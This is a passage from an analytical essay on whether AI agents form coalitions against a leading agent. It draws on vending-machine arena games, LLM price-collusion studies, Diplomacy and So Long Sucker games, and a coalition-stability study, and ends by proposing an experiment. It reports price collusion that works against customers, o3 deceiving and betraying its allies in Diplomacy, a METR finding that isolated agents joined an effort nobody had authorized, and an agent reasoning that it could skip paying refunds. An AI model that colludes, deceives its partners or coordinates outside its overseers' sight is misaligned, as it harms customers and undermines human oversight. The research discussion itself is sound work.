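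### Why nobody ganged up on the leading machine

GPT-6 Sol was the clear leader in the September games, ending with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Sol held 40 percent of the three models' money, so if money were military strength, the other two together would have beaten it. The two trailing models formed no cartel against Sol, though they could have weakened it peacefully, for instance by sharing their cheapest suppliers or coordinating price cuts on its best-selling drinks.

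This is poor evidence against balancing, because the leader was hardly a threat. Sol couldn't seize its rivals' machines or shut them down, so weakening Sol would help a trailing agent only if it brought that agent more customers. The naval powers that European states mostly left alone were similar in that they didn't threaten to conquer anyone.

The wording of the goal could change this. Andon's published instructions for the single-player version refer only to the model's own balance. TechRepublic describes the goal in the July games as making more money than the other models, and an agent with that goal benefits whenever the leader loses money. Researchers testing for alliances need to specify whether agents should maximize their own balance or finish ahead of the others.

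The agents had a reason to agree on prices. All three made less in the Arena than in single-player runs, by 27 percent for GPT-6 Sol, 25 percent for Grok 4.7 and 12 percent for Opus 5.5. Competing for the same customers would explain some of that drop even without price cuts, but a cartel could probably have recovered part of it.

Real businesses may eventually give better evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, models come up with business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In the early standings, Santa Picked Up, a seasonal business along the lines of letters from Santa, has four sales and a loss of $177, and a service that prints funeral programs has two sales and a loss of $503. These businesses are so small and different that they barely compete with one another yet.

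### Raising prices without talking

The vending agents made their deals by email, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that models can keep prices high without exchanging messages. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products over hundreds of rounds. In each round, each agent saw past prices and its own profits, wrote notes for later rounds and set a new price. The instructions were to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

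Prices settled above the competitive level. They were higher when the instructions included a warning against any action that would hurt profits, and lower when they included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' notes included the aim of avoiding price wars. A developer could therefore create or prevent a cartel by adding a harmless-looking sentence to the instructions.

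In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave their agents several products to sell. Without any instruction to collude, the agents tended to divide the market, each concentrating on a different product. Suppose two firms without costs sell two products, and the price of each product is 1 minus the total quantity of it sold. If both firms sell both products, each price is 1/3 and each firm earns 0.22. If each firm sells a different product, each price is 1/2 and each firm earns 0.25. Dividing the market therefore raises each firm's profit by about 13 percent and prices by 50 percent.

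Firms may also specialize because they are good at different things, so market division isn't always collusion. Both experiments still suggest that AI agents can find arrangements at a third party's expense even if people block their messages, which would weaken one of Drexler's safeguards. They provide little evidence about a dominant agent, since a pair of firms has no third competitor to attack or recruit.

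### Stopping the leader in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy includes the threat that the vending machines lacked. Seven powers fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player needs a majority, 18, to win. A player with 16 is dominant but doesn't have a decisive advantage, because the others still hold 18 between them. If that player takes two more centers, all the others lose.

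*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why alliances in this game are hard to read. Players negotiate in private pairs, so nobody knows for certain what the others have agreed. Promises aren't binding, and a player can promise the same army to two partners. All players then give their orders at once.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022, but it had trained on human games and relied on a separate planning algorithm. General-purpose language models now make promises, scheme and betray one another in the game without special training. In 2025 the media company Every had a dozen of them play against one another, with a model controlling each of the seven powers.

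In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Germany and looked likely to win, so OpenAI's o3 led a coalition to stop it. o3's recruits included Claude Opus 4, which had started out as Gemini's ally. o3 promised Claude a four-way draw, although the game had to have a single winner, and soon eliminated it. Every recounts that o3 was also secretly protecting Germany from elimination, but changed course at the last moment and won.

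This is the clearest known case of AI agents uniting against a leader. The coalition stopped Gemini, but it lasted only until its organizer could win alone. Keeping Germany alive probably helped o3, because Germany would distract o3's partners and could still become an ally against them. The partners seem to have considered whether they could beat the leader, but not who would be strongest afterwards. Agents that reasoned like those in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model would have considered that first.

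In another game, o3 played Italy and spent more than 40 game years assuring Germany that they were allies while organizing Germany's downfall. The Claude models kept looking for peace even when this meant certain defeat. Whether a coalition forms and holds may therefore depend on which models are playing. A maximizer might offer peace to a leader, but it would abandon the offer once keeping it meant certainly losing everything. Every chose these games because they were dramatic, so they show that a coalition against a leader can form, but not how often a leader provokes one.

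So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and others designed in 1950, makes betrayal unavoidable because players need allies to survive but only one can win. In 162 games among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, the players made 15,736 decisions and sent 4,768 messages. GPT-OSS won 67 percent of the short games, in which each player had three chips, and 10 percent of the longer ones, in which each had seven. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent. The longer games may have given the others time to combine against GPT-OSS, or it may have planned badly over more moves, and win rates alone can't show which.

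Games with a single winner also leave out settlements, which are a large part of the theory. A paperclip maximizer would accept 30 percent of the steel and let others keep the rest, so weaker agents can settle with a leader. In Every's version of Diplomacy, second place is worth nothing, so no settlement can last and every ally eventually has a reason to cheat. The Arena has the opposite bias, because all the agents can do well together and none can destroy another. The rules therefore partly explain the betrayal in Diplomacy and the cartels in the Arena.

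### Choosing a team

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) measured how stable agents' alliances were, though in a setting without enemies. Six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, every agent compared its current team with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An outcome counted as Nash-stable if no agent preferred another team or working alone. If agents were still moving after 30 rounds, the episode counted as unstable.

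The researchers ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of forming teams, or 2,400 in total. They also measured consistency, meaning how often an agent gave the same answer when it faced the same choice again.

| How the teams formed | Stable episodes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | |
| Agents stated a preference directly | 41.8% | 64% |
| Agents joined whichever team offered the most at once | 52.1% | 71% |
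| Agents reasoned step by step | 58.4% | 74% |
| Agents reasoned several times and took a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Agents worked through each team's skills, gaps, value and costs | 73.2% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on consistency than on choosing well. If an episode depends on five close decisions, an agent population with 86 percent consistency would repeat all five of its earlier answers 47 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a population with 64 percent consistency. In one unstable episode, a GPT-4 agent kept joining and leaving the same team because its preference kept changing.

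Such indecision could break up a coalition against a leader even without bribes or betrayal, especially if the coalition needs every member. If each of three allies had to confirm its decision once, and the same percentages applied, all three would remain 64 percent of the time at the higher consistency and 26 percent at the lower.

The 73.2 percent doesn't mean that the agents found the teams that were best for them. In the study, a team's value is the average of its highest scores in each of three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*<sup>1.3</sup>, where *k* is the number of members. The members share this value equally. The first GPT-4 agent scores 0.68 in mathematics, 0.73 in factual knowledge and 0.76 in logic, so working alone is worth 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 to it. With its best partner, the average rises to 0.75 but the penalty rises to 0.37, leaving 0.19 each. Larger teams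 are worse still, and by this formula every agent should have worked alone.

The stability check relies on the agents' stated preferences, so it measures how settled they were rather than how well they had chosen. The setting was also friendly, since no team could attack another, there were no spoils to argue over, and the researchers assumed that agents reported their preferences truthfully. Mixed teams gave more accurate answers than teams from a single developer, but they were less stable than all-GPT-4 or all-Claude teams. This weakly suggests that agents with similar origins find it easier to stay together.

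### How joint misconduct might spread

Agents have also acted together outside business simulations and games. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated AI agents had joined a common effort that nobody had authorized. They had no dominant rival to oppose, so this doesn't show how agents would treat a leader. But if some agents join in because others have, imitation could affect a contest with a leader too. When a coalition needs seven of ten weak agents to join, each may hold back because it expects the others to. Two or three early volunteers might be enough to bring in the rest if agents copy what they see, but an early defection to the leader could spread the same way.

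### How far the results carry over to maximizers

The models in these experiments learned from human writing, which includes spy novels and discussions of price wars and Diplomacy strategy. When o3 organizes a coalition against the leading player, it may have worked out that this serves its interests, or it may be copying what people usually do in such writing. The two explanations predict different moves only in unusual situations where opposing the strongest player would be a mistake.

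Several models also shared much of their training, so a dozen players provide fewer than a dozen independent tests of what intelligent agents do. Rival maximizers with separate histories might find it harder to guess one another's plans or to agree on what is fair.

Instructions also make the results harder to interpret. A model prompted to increase its bank balance keeps its other habits. Opus 5.5 gave up possible profits by refusing cartels, and some Claude models preferred losing at Diplomacy to breaking the peace. A maximizer would refuse a profitable cartel only if it expected punishment or a better offer. A model following instructions in a game can also behave more ruthlessly than it would elsewhere. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because its customers were only part of the simulation.

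The samples are also small. If collusion happened in half of all games, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in four games. If it happened in 30 percent, the chance would be 24 percent. The September games alone can't rule out fairly frequent collusion, though the thirty or so refusals by Opus 5.5 make it much less likely for that model. A new version can also behave quite differently two months later.

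The experiments show that current models can propose a cartel, notice when a partner cheats, recruit allies against a leader and deceive them for years of game time. A paperclip maximizer of similar intelligence could presumably do the same. The experiments are weaker evidence of whether it would choose to, because the agents tested had different goals.

### An experiment that would test the question

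A direct test would need a leader that can destroy its rivals, a prize that agents can divide, and scores that depend only on how much each agent keeps. Researchers could start from Vinacke and Arkoff's board game, in which the two weaker players allied in 59 of 90 games when the weights were 4, 3 and 2. If AI agents chose partners at random, the two weaker ones would ally in a third of games. With about 25 games, researchers could distinguish a true rate of two-thirds from this random rate roughly nine times out of ten.

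The AI version should let allies break their agreements, which the original didn't. It should also assign strengths at random among different models, to separate the effects of a model's strength from those of its reputation or style. Private messages would show who made offers to whom. Kulkarni and colleagues have developed a method for identifying agreements in such conversations and estimating which ones the players will honor. This would help measure how long each alliance lasted.

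A second stage could use four agents and change one condition at a time. The theory makes a different prediction for each version.

| Strengths and rules | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| 48, 22, 16, 14, with no binding promises | The three weaker agents eliminate the leader |
| 48, 30, 12, 10, with no binding promises | Nobody attacks, because agent 30 would expel its allies |
| 48, 22, 16, 14 and an outsider with 5 | The leader survives |
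| 48, 22, 16, 14, with binding promises | The leader makes a deal, on terms that depend on who commits first |
| 53, 22, 16, 14, with no binding promises | The leader eliminates everyone |

Researchers could then let the leader grow by a few percent each round and see whether the others unite before it passes half of the total. They could also save the position just before an alliance forms and replay it many times with one change, such as a secret offer from the leader.

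It would be better to run the same games with agents that learned from scratch, with the steel they keep as their only reward, because prompting a chat model to care only about steel wouldn't make it a maximizer. These agents would have no human stories to imitate, though they would be worse at negotiating in words and might learn tricks that work only in this game. If they behaved like the language models, that would suggest the incentives caused the behavior.

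The most informative comparison is between the first two rows of the table. In both, the leader has 48 units and the other three have 52 between them. Agents that follow the human habit of opposing whoever is strongest should attack in both, while agents that work out who would be left at the end should attack only in the first.
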